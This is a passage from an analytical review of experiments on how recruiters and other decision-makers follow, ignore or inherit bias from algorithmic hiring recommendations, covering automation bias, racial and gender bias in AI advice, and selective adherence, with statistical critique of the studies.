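| Tool alone is right | Recruiter examines | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% of candidates | 99.7% |
| 70% | 75% | 97.0% |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% |

As the tool improves from 60% to 80%, the final decisions get worse, because the recruiter checks less and the tool's improvement doesn't make up for it. Decisions improve again only when the tool is very good. The recruiter's own payoff, net of effort, rises throughout, from 0.80 in the first row to 0.96 in the last, so she has no reason to resist the change.

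The decline depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, but no recruiter reads CVs that well. Dell'Acqua says that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped. Decisions would still get worse at first, but with the best tools they would end up much better than at the starting point.

His model has a single precision for all candidates, but a biased tool's precision would differ by group. To extend his example, suppose the tool is right about 95% of group A and 80% of group B, and the recruiter believes the 95% applies to everyone. She then examines 19% of group B, and her final decisions about that group are wrong 12% of the time. If she knew the true figure for group B, she would examine 45% of the group and be wrong 4% of the time. Her final decisions about group A are wrong 2% of the time.

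### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He asked them to judge mathematical ability alone and built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy so, unlike researchers in most hiring studies, he knew the right answer for every candidate.

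Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of four conditions: no tool, a tool that was right about 75% of candidates, one that was right about 85%, or a "perfect" one that reported the correct answer. He told them how accurate their tool was. They first reviewed four applications without it and eight with it, and learned after each whether their decision was correct. They then reviewed 32 more without feedback, and the main results include only these. After he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained.

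In the table, each figure for accuracy, score and time with a tool equals the average for recruiters without one plus his estimate of the tool's effect. The score, from 1 to 10, combines correctness with the recruiter's stated confidence.

| Tool | Recommendations followed | Decisions correct | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
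| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool (p < 0.01). They did not click on significantly more sections of the application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened. The effect also weakened during the session. Recruiters with the weaker tool took 12.5 seconds longer than those with no tool in the first half of the 32 applications, and 7.8 seconds longer in the second.

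The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the lower-quality tool made correct decisions one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also scored about 0.2 points higher on the confidence-weighted measure, a borderline result (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a lower-quality tool. His data support the claim that recruiters paid less attention to the better tool, but they hardly establish that it led to worse hiring decisions.

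Inattention also cannot fully explain the recruiters' errors. Recruiters who always followed the 85% accurate tool would have been right about 85% of the time, but the group that had it was right only 74% of the time. They must have overridden correct advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Recruiters with the perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was almost never wrong.

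He attributes the benefit of the weaker tool mainly to experienced recruiters. It raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and that of less experienced recruiters by 0.4, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the two groups differed. The perfect tool raised accuracy by 10.9 points among experienced recruiters and 16.8 among less experienced ones, which suggests that the experienced recruiters were more willing to override it.

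The experiment did not test group bias. Recruiters saw the candidates' names, but the paper does not compare results between groups. Dell'Acqua told recruiters who had an imperfect tool that its mistakes were on close calls, which gave them no reason to suspect that it might be worse for one group. Testing whether recruiters would notice such a pattern requires experiments with racially biased advice.

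### What recruiters say about algorithms and what they do

Algorithm aversion appears to be the opposite problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake preferred to rely on human forecasts, even when the humans made mistakes too. Other studies suggest that people especially prefer human judgement for tasks they regard as subjective or ethical, which is how many see hiring. In Dell'Acqua's model, underestimating the tool can only improve the final decisions, because it makes the recruiter check more and her checks never fail. But a real recruiter who distrusts a good tool may replace its recommendations with her own worse judgement.

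*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) compared what recruiters say about algorithms with what they do. The participants were 694 people in France who take part in hiring at their companies. Each read a job description for an HR manager and two fictitious CVs, one of which matched it clearly better. Some received no advice. Others saw a recommendation for either the better or the worse candidate, attributed to either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm from an invented start-up, HR Predict. Participants then rated both candidates, chose one and reported how much they trusted the advice.

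The recruiters said that they trusted the human expert more, by about 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. This held even when the expert recommended the worse candidate. Their choices went the other way:

| Advice | Recruiters who ranked the worse candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert recommends the worse candidate | 40.0% |
| Algorithm recommends the worse candidate | 55.4% |

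The difference between the last two rows is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Good advice from either source did not significantly widen the gap between the two candidates' ratings. In this experiment, the algorithm therefore influenced recruiters mainly when its advice was wrong.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about calling this automation bias. More than a third of recruiters chose the worse candidate without any advice, so the advice cannot account for all the bad choices. Some recruiters may also have deferred because they thought the algorithm had detected something in the CVs that they had missed, which would be a considered decision, though a mistaken one. Also, 63.1% of the participants had never used such a tool, so the results may not apply well to recruiters who use one every day.

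### How one person can do both

The two tendencies can coexist because people often do not act on their stated trust. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated advice lower when it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. Distrust alone does not correct a mistake, because a recruiter who thinks little of the scores still has to make the effort to read every applicant's CV to find out which scores are wrong.

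She also reacts only to the errors she notices. If the tool rejects a former colleague whose work she knows, she may override it, call it useless, and decide about the next two people she knows without consulting it. Later that afternoon, she may accept 40 of its rejections without opening a CV. The obvious mistake has made her averse to using the tool for candidates she can judge herself, but she still doesn't check its advice on strangers. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters with the 85% tool showed a similar mixture as a group. They spent no more time on each application than recruiters without a tool, yet rejected a quarter of the tool's advice. It is unclear from the averages whether the same individuals did both.

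Reviewers are more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it when it arrives before they have formed a view, when the system has a reputation for accuracy, when they have a heavy mental load, or when the output is hard to verify. They are more likely to be averse to the system when its errors are visible or the task seems to need human judgement. Being required to use a system may also increase aversion. In interviews by Ochmann and colleagues, cited by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, people expressed more aversion to systems they had to use, but the researchers did not observe what those people did.

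According to Romeo and Conti, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew very little about AI tended to be averse to it, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew a great deal were the most balanced. A short introduction to the software might therefore move a sceptical recruiter into the group that over-relies most. However, nobody in that study learned about AI as part of the experiment, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the groups.

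Professional experience has similarly mixed effects. It usually gives clinicians at least some protection against following wrong advice, but in the French experiment, recruiters with more hiring experience were, if anything, more likely to choose the worse candidate on the algorithm's advice (p = 0.053). Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that expertise in traditional recruitment does not transfer to an opaque tool. Another possible reason is that clinicians can often learn the correct diagnosis, whereas recruiters rarely get such feedback.

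## How biased recommendations change whom people select

In the experiments on automation bias, the advice was sometimes wrong, but its errors had no known connection to applicants' race or sex. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when recommendations favour one race. They describe their experiment as the largest so far on decisions people make with racially biased AI.

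### Four equal candidates, three interviews

The researchers recruited members of the US public through the online platform Prolific and had usable data from 528 of them. Many had some experience of hiring or managing staff, but they were not a sample of professional recruiters. Each participant worked through four scenarios. In each one, they saw a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

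Two of the five candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally well qualified. The fifth had a CV written for a different occupation and served as an attention check. The candidates were men, and their names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Eight of the 16 occupations were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, with average salaries above $110,000. The other eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, which pay less than $35,000.

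Participants saw simulated AI recommendations, shown as a green tick or a red cross. The first scenario had no recommendations, and the other three came in random order. In one of these, a neutral tool ticked one White and one non-White candidate. In another, a severely biased tool ticked both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

The last tool was moderately biased, at rates Wilson and colleagues took from real software. They had three language models rank 16,384 CVs by how closely each matched the job descriptions, then counted who made the top 10%. On average, the models favoured White candidates for both high-status and low-status jobs. For some participants, they reversed these rates to simulate a tool that favours non-White candidates just as strongly.

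The researchers discarded scenarios in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate or a programming error had distorted the recommendations, leaving 1,526 scenarios. In each, the participant had chosen two candidates of one race and one of the other, so the researchers measured how often White candidates were in the majority. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model.

| Tool | Recommendations favouring White candidates (high-status / low-status jobs) | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
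|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% / 50% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 73.7% / 76.5% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% / 100% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 26.3% / 23.5% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours non-White candidates | 0% / 0% | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With biased advice, their choices moved towards whichever race the tool favoured. Whether the non-White candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic made no significant difference. The severely biased tools shifted choices significantly in every comparison, while the moderately biased ones did so in five of eight, so the evidence for their effect is weaker.

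The abstract's figure of "up to 90%" comes from severe bias in high-status jobs. It refers to the share of choices with a majority from the favoured race, which is not the same as the share of interviews that went to that race. If White candidates are in the majority in a share $m$ of choices, a White candidate's chance of selection is $(1+m)/2$ and a non-White candidate's is $(2-m)/2$. The impact ratio for non-White candidates is therefore

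$$r=\frac{2-m}{1+m}$$

For high-status jobs, the ratio is about 1 when people get no advice. It falls to 0.71 with the tool that moderately favours White candidates and to 0.58 with the severely biased one, both below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio could not fall below 0.5 in this experiment because everyone had to pick at least one candidate of each race, a requirement that employers' shortlists don't have.

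Participants did not copy the tool every time. If they had always taken both ticked candidates and filled the third place at random from the other qualified ones, they would have matched the severely biased tool's preference 100% of the time. They matched it 90% of the time, the rate expected if they copied the ticks in about 81% of scenarios and chose as they would have done alone in the rest.

### Taking a bias test first

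Some participants took an *implicit association test* before they chose candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. If people sort faster when White faces share a key with words like "competent" than when Black faces do, they are scored as associating being White with having high status. Some employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training.

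Participants who chose candidates before taking the test tended to favour White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. This difference shrank or reversed among those who took the test first. Compared with the first group, their preference for high-status jobs was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where preference for them was 12.6% lower.

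The paper supports a weaker claim than the one in the University of Washington's news report on the study, that bias dropped by 13% when participants began with the test. The order of the tasks did change how choices varied with job status (p = 0.006), but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant. The effect is also an average across all scenarios, including those without advice. Wilson and colleagues found no significant evidence that the test changed how participants responded to the biased tools in particular (p = 0.62). The test may have made people less inclined to match race to job status without making them better at resisting a recommendation. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

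### People who thought little of the advice

After the task, 8% of participants rated the recommendations as poor and 15% said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions, but many of these people had still followed them. When selecting for high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates when the tool severely favoured non-White candidates than when they had no recommendations.

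Among people who called the advice unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when a severely biased tool matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. Their choices shifted by 49.3 points when the tool went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a stereotypical bias more easily and discount it.

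These results are exploratory and come from small groups. The 8% who rated the advice as poor were about 42 people, and perhaps ten of them saw the combination behind the 44.6-point figure. They also rated the advice after choosing, so the ratings may partly reflect how they wanted to see their own decisions.

### Blind trust or tie-breaking

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the researchers, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate the AI biases that enter their decisions. The experiment does not establish this, because following the tool did not lower the quality of the people participants chose.

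Wilson and colleagues tried to make the qualified candidates equal. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, 40 people rated them, and the researchers used the four with the most similar ratings. The differences stayed large only for home health aides. Participants therefore had to leave out one of four good candidates with little reason to prefer any of them. The tool never ticked the unqualified candidate, so everyone it ticked was qualified. A participant who read every CV closely, found a tie and let the ticks settle it would make the same choice as someone who read nothing and copied the ticks. The careful reader could also honestly say afterwards that the advice had not been important.

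The attention check does not always separate these two people. Someone who selects two ticked candidates and picks a third at random from the remaining three will choose the unqualified candidate, and so be dropped from the data, only a third of the time.

Participants also had little chance to recognise the bias. A tool that ticks two of the four qualified candidates at random will tick two of the same race a third of the time. Each participant saw the severely biased tool only once, so two ticks for White candidates could easily have been a coincidence. In low-status jobs, the moderately and severely biased tools that a participant saw even favoured opposite races. A recruiter who uses one tool for months has far more evidence to judge it by, although *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) found that about 60% of participants failed to notice a bias in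 hiring recommendations.

To tell blind trust from tie-breaking, an experiment has to make the candidates unequal. Suppose a reviewer chooses between candidates A and B, and the odds of choosing A depend on A's lead in quality, $d$, and on the tool's tick, $t$, which is 1 if the tool ticks only A and −1 if it ticks only B:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta\,d+\gamma\,t$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight that the reviewer gives to quality and $\gamma$ the weight that she gives to the tick. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, $d$ was close to zero throughout, so $\beta$ had almost no effect on the choices and nobody can estimate it from them. For illustration, set $\gamma$ at 2.2, which makes a reviewer choose the ticked candidate 90% of the time when the two are equal. One reviewer ignores quality ($\beta=0$), while another gives each point of quality as much weight as the tick ($\beta=2.2$):

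| Lead of the unticked candidate | Ticked candidate chosen: blind trust | Ticked candidate chosen: tie-breaking | Half of reviewers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 point | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 points | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Only the first row resembles the experiment, and it is the same for everyone. In a better design, the system would sometimes tick a clearly weaker candidate, and some participants would make a decision before seeing the advice. Researchers would also record which CVs participants open.

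Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, offers another way to separate the two. Let $H$ be the share of suitable candidates whom a reviewer accepts and $F$ the share of unsuitable ones. With $z$ as the inverse of the normal distribution, her ability to tell them apart and her threshold for accepting someone are

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

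Suppose that, with a biased tool, a reviewer accepts 84% of suitable and 50% of unsuitable candidates from the favoured group, and 50% and 16% from the other group. She distinguishes suitable from unsuitable candidates equally well in both groups ($d'$ is about 1), but her threshold for accepting them is −0.5 for the favoured group and 0.5 for the other. A reviewer who copied recommendations unrelated to quality would have a $d'$ of zero. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this method to compare ways of presenting AI support. Recommendations lowered participants' threshold for saying yes even where their performance did not change, and expertise did not prevent the shift.

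Other hiring experiments show that people also follow advice when it leads to worse choices. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees, in which incorrect advice consistently lowered performance because people failed to dismiss it. In the French experiment with two unequal CVs, an algorithm's bad advice raised the share of recruiters who preferred the worse candidate by about 20 percentage points. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, severely biased tools shifted choices for high-status jobs by about 40 points when the candidates were equal. The two experiments differ too much to compare closely, but their results could both reflect a mixture of people using the advice to break ties and trusting it too much.

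A biased tool can exclude many people just by breaking ties. A popular vacancy may attract dozens of applicants whom a recruiter cannot tell apart on paper. If the tool settles every tie in favour of one race, applicants of the other race lose interviews. The people hired are just as good, so an employer that checks only the quality of its hires would not notice.

### Accuracy and gender bias

An earlier experiment used a task with right and wrong answers, so it can show how a tool affects people's accuracy as well as their bias. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers gave people eight short professional biographies and asked them to find the four that belonged to a certain occupation. The other four came from an occupation that software often confuses with it. The pairs were attorneys and paralegals,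 surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. Each group of four had equal numbers of women and men. The researchers removed names where they could, but pronouns still revealed a person's gender.

The participants were online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in August and September 2019. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from one of three sources: coin flips, a *bag-of-words* model based on which words a text contains, regardless of order, or a small single-layer neural network. The screen looked the same for all three sources, and the instructions told participants they could disregard the recommendations.

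Averaged across the six occupations, the results were as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of advice | Correct: source alone | Correct: person with advice | Wrong recommendations that people's decisions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% | – |
| Coin flips | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Bag-of-words model | 83% | 72% | 76% |

Both trained models made people more accurate, but people using either model did much worse than the model alone. On its own, the neural network was slightly better than the bag-of-words model, yet it helped people less.

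Coin-flip advice changed many decisions but left average accuracy almost unchanged, because it helped about as often as it hurt. When the coin flip was wrong, participants' decisions matched it 62% of the time, so they were right only 38% of the time (last column). To reach 57% accuracy overall, they must have been right about 75% of the time when the coin flip was correct.

Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of women in the right occupation whom a person or model selected, minus the same share for men. This is a difference in error rates, because every candidate in the right occupation who was not selected was a false rejection. The table shows this gap in percentage points for the three occupations with the clearest patterns. Positive numbers favour women, and an asterisk marks a significant gap (p < 0.01).

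| Occupation | Person alone | Neural network alone | Person with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | Person with bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9* | 11* | 3 | 23* | 15* |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Teacher | 10* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

When people used the bag-of-words model, their choices of surgeons favoured men by 16 points, the same gap as the model's. When they used the neural network, their choices showed no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations, even though the network's own choices showed a gap in three. For paralegals, people and the network both favoured women when they worked separately, but people using the network showed no significant gap. An employer therefore cannot determine the bias of its final decisions by auditing the tool, even if it also knows how its recruiters decide alone.

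People who received coin-flip recommendations also favoured male surgeons, by a significant 13 points, although the recommendations themselves had no significant gender gap. Part of the 16-point gap in selections made with the bag-of-words model may therefore have a cause other than the model's bias.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people conformed more to the bag-of-words model because its reasoning is easier to grasp. However, participants saw no explanations and had only eight recommendations per set from which to infer any reasoning. The same misleading biographies may also have caused errors by both the model and people, in which case people would have made those mistakes without seeing its recommendations. The researchers found little difference in how often people working alone agreed with each model, but they counted all decisions and did not examine the models' mistakes separately.

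The models are now very old, and results from a single-layer network are weak evidence of how people would respond to the language models that employers use today. There appears to be no published replication with current models. The direction of the bias may also have changed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that current language models widely tend to score women higher, although in one study ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements in its evaluations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's.

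### After the advice stops

An employer that discovers a bias can switch the tool off, but its recruiters may keep making decisions in the way they learned from it. Wilson and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether this happens, because participants always did the scenario without advice first. The best evidence comes from a simulated medical task, so it applies to hiring only by analogy.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed participants images of made-up tissue samples that contained dark and light cells. For half of the participants, samples with more dark cells were positive for a fictitious disease and those with more light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the rest. An AI suggested an answer for each image. It was right about every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.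 People without the AI classified these samples correctly more than 90% of the time.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misclassified 2.21 of the ten problem samples on average, compared with 0.69 among those who did not. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added another phase. The table shows how often each group misclassified the problem samples:

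| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was removed, errors fell by about half in Experiment 2 but remained well above those of people who had never used it. In Experiment 3, errors did not fall significantly. The last row shows that practising alone first did not protect people either. They classified the samples almost perfectly on their own, but began making the AI's mistakes as soon as it appeared.

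The AI also influenced how people judged cases it had never classified. The phase without AI included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gives no answer. In Experiment 3, people who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had not yet seen it. Recruiters face many close calls, where a habit learned from the tool would be hard to spot because neither decision is obviously wrong.

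Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on an AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The second explanation fits better because the effect spread to ambiguous samples and errors stayed high throughout the later phase of Experiment 3. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent the effect, since 80.7% of participants in that experiment did notice them.

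The second phase followed directly after the first, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. Errors in the later phase of Experiment 2 also varied so much between people that some must have copied the AI's mistake often, while many others rarely or never did.

In three further experiments with the same kind of task, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people acquired. In the third, however, people with the AI made more errors than people without it, even after the warning. The results did not differ significantly between an AI that wrongly declared healthy samples diseased and one that wrongly declared diseased samples healthy. If the same is true in hiring, a tool that wrongly rejects members of a group could have as lasting an effect on its users as one that wrongly advances them.

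Other researchers have found similar effects. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found in several domains that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves.

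If recruiters respond in the same way, bypassing a tool protects candidates less than it seems to. Suppose a tool has given low scores to applicants with foreign degrees for a year, and a recruiter has come to see such degrees as a weakness. If she judges the next applicant without opening the tool, the employer will record her decision as an independent human judgement, even though the tool helped to form it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of recruiters a biased tool and another a neutral one, then removing both and having everyone judge the same matched CVs a week later. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

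## How reviewers' own prejudices decide which advice they follow

A biased tool can shift its users' judgement, but they also have opinions about applicants before they see any recommendation. Suppose a recruiter already thinks less of applicants with Turkish names, and the tool gives one of them a low score. She shows selective adherence if she follows the score more readily because it fits her stereotype, and automation bias if she would follow a low score whoever the applicant was.

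### Telling selective adherence from automation bias

The difference is hard to see in an employer's records. Suppose a reviewer is choosing between a man and an equally qualified woman, and without a tool would pick the man 60% of the time. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the reviewer's choice would match a tool's recommendation.

| Reviewer | Tool recommends the man | Tool recommends the woman |
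|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 60% | 40% |
| Has automation bias | 80% | 60% |
| Adheres selectively | 80% | 40% |

In every row, the recruiter's choices match the tool more often when it recommends the man. An auditor can't conclude from such a gap that she follows advice selectively, because she would produce one even if she never looked at the tool. The auditor needs to know how far the advice moves her from what she would have done alone. With automation bias, it moves her 20 points in either direction, whereas with selective adherence it moves her 20 points towards the man and not at all towards the woman.

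The same idea can be written as a formula. Let $v$ be the reviewer's own preference, from −1 for men to 1 for women. Let $t$ be 1 if the tool recommends the woman, −1 if it recommends the man and 0 if there is no tool. For equally qualified candidates,

$$P(\text{picks the woman})=\tfrac12+\pi v+\gamma t+\delta v\,|t|$$

Here $\pi$ is the effect of the reviewer's preference when she decides alone, $\gamma$ is the effect of the advice on everyone, and $\delta$ is the extra effect of advice that suits her. Automation bias means that $\gamma > 0$, and selective adherence means that $\delta > 0$. Her preference has weight $\pi$ without a tool and $\pi+\delta$ with one, so selective adherence predicts that reviewers' preferences will affect their choices more when they have a tool. To test this, researchers need a measure of each reviewer's preferences and a comparison group without advice.

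### Three experiments in the Dutch public sector

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc introduced the term in 2023 and tested the idea in three experiments in the Netherlands. Their evidence comes from public administration, not from recruiters who use screening tools.

The researchers tested for automation bias by comparing how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This test is narrower than the usual definition of automation bias, because it would not detect someone who copied both kinds of advice without checking.

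The second experiment, with 904 people, did find selective adherence. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's summary, participants were more likely to rely on a negative assessment when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, which suggests that it applies to advice in general, not only to advice from algorithms.

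The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who make such decisions for a living, and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, or the earlier finding may have been partly chance. The original evidence for selective adherence is therefore one positive result and one failed replication.

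### A tool that marks down Turkish applicants

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach studied this question in hiring. Their 260 participants were German speakers, mostly students and employees, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources. Each helped fill two jobs, one for a manager in artificial intelligence and one for a software developer.

For each job, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, age, degrees, previous positions and a score from 0 to 100% on a slider they could move. Five applicants had German names and no immigrant background, two had Turkish names, and one had neither background. The researchers built the profiles in equally qualified pairs. For half the participants, the scores within a pair differed by at most two points. For the other half, the tool scored each Turkish applicant 10 points below his German counterpart.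 Participants then saw a final selection of two applicants, which the researchers had fixed in advance. In the biased version, this selection never included a Turkish applicant.

People changed the scores slightly more when the tool was biased (p = 0.005), and their changes mostly reduced the bias. Averaging the published figures for the four German–Turkish pairs shows that participants narrowed the 10-point gap by about 6 points. In the unbiased version, where there was no gap to correct, they moved the scores by less than 2 points in the Turkish applicants' favor. The corrections in the biased version ranged from 11 points for one pair of applicants for a manager job to less than 2 points for one pair of developer applicants. Some participants lowered Turkish applicants' scores even further.

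Many who corrected the biased tool's scores did not recognise the bias. When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased tool said that it favoured Germans, and 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased tool said the same about theirs. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that participants may have fixed individual scores that looked wrong without seeing a pattern. Dissatisfaction with the final selection better predicted whether people reported the bias. In the manager round, 52% of those dissatisfied with the biased tool's selection reported it, compared with 23% of those who were satisfied.

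### Do people with negative attitudes notice less?

The study measured attitudes towards Turkish people in three ways. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that Turkish people should not push themselves where they are not wanted. They also reported how often they had felt sympathy for Turkish people living in Germany, and a third scale measured their stereotypes about Turkish men as managers.

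If selective adherence were strong, people with negative attitudes should have left the scores alone. The researchers correlated the three measures with the size of the corrections in each of the two rounds, and only one of the six correlations was significant. People with warmer feelings made somewhat larger changes in the manager round (r = −0.156; the sign is negative because of how the scale runs). This correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation. Even if none of the effects existed, six independent tests would give at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

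The test also has two design problems. It appears to include the participants whose tool was unbiased, who had no biased advice to follow. It also counts changes in either direction, so someone who marked every Turkish applicant down by 20 points would score the same as someone who marked them all up by 20.

The results were clearer for whether participants noticed the bias. People who agreed more with the statements on the first scale were less likely to report that the tool favoured Germans (p = 0.003). Each additional point on the five-point scale about doubled the odds of not reporting it. The other two measures had no significant relationship with noticing, and the first scale explained only about 5% of the variation. The model based on that scale classified 73.5% of participants correctly, but predicting "did not notice" for everyone would have been equally accurate, since 191 of the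 260 reported no bias.

This analysis, too, seems to cover all 260 people. For half of them, "no bias" was the right answer. The result could therefore mean either that people with negative attitudes are worse at seeing discrimination against Turkish applicants, or that they are less inclined to say an algorithm favours Germans, whether or not it does. Participants also answered the attitude questions after the task, so what they had just seen may have affected their answers.

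Either reading matters for an employer that relies on recruiters to report problems, because recruiters who share a bias may be the least likely to report it. But the study does not show that prejudiced participants followed the biased scores more closely.

### 1,411 professionals and two kinds of tool

A much larger experiment tested professionals and, unlike the German study, included a comparison group that worked without a tool. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 706 human resources professionals and 705 bankers in Italy and Germany. The bankers decided whom to lend to, so results that pool the two professions are partly evidence about lending.

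To create a pool of real applicants, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The human resources professionals then chose which applicant to "hire" for this task from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education and income, along with a score from a short questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for an interview.

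A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third used a "generic" tool, which the researchers had trained on all six characteristics. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest used a "fair" tool, which left out gender and nationality. Bias here means unequal grades, not unequal error rates. On this task, the biased tool was the more useful one for the employer:

| Average sums solved by the applicant | No tool | Fair tool | Generic tool |
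|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Whom the tool recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The average applicant solved 61 sums, so the professionals chose no better than chance. Following the generic tool would have earned them about 80 cents more per hire, and following the fair tool only about 20 cents more. These figures may overstate the benefit of both tools, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants.

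The researchers told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and checked that they had understood. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so users could see a man get a plus for gender and a woman get a minus. Even so, users rated the generic tool about as fair as the other tool. Among the human resources professionals, the ratings differed by 0.14 on a four-point scale, which could easily be chance.

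### "Largely ignored" or followed equally

Published summaries of this experiment seem to conflict. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the tools' advice, and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead emphasises that overseers were equally likely to follow fair and unfair tools.

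The first half of the 2024 statement and the whole of the 2025 one are both true. Each applicant had an overall grade on a five-step scale, and the grades within a pair differed by at most two steps. When one applicant was two steps ahead, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Pure guessing would give 50%. If someone copied the tool in a share $q$ of choices and tossed a coin in the rest, then

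$$0.5+\frac q2=0.55$$

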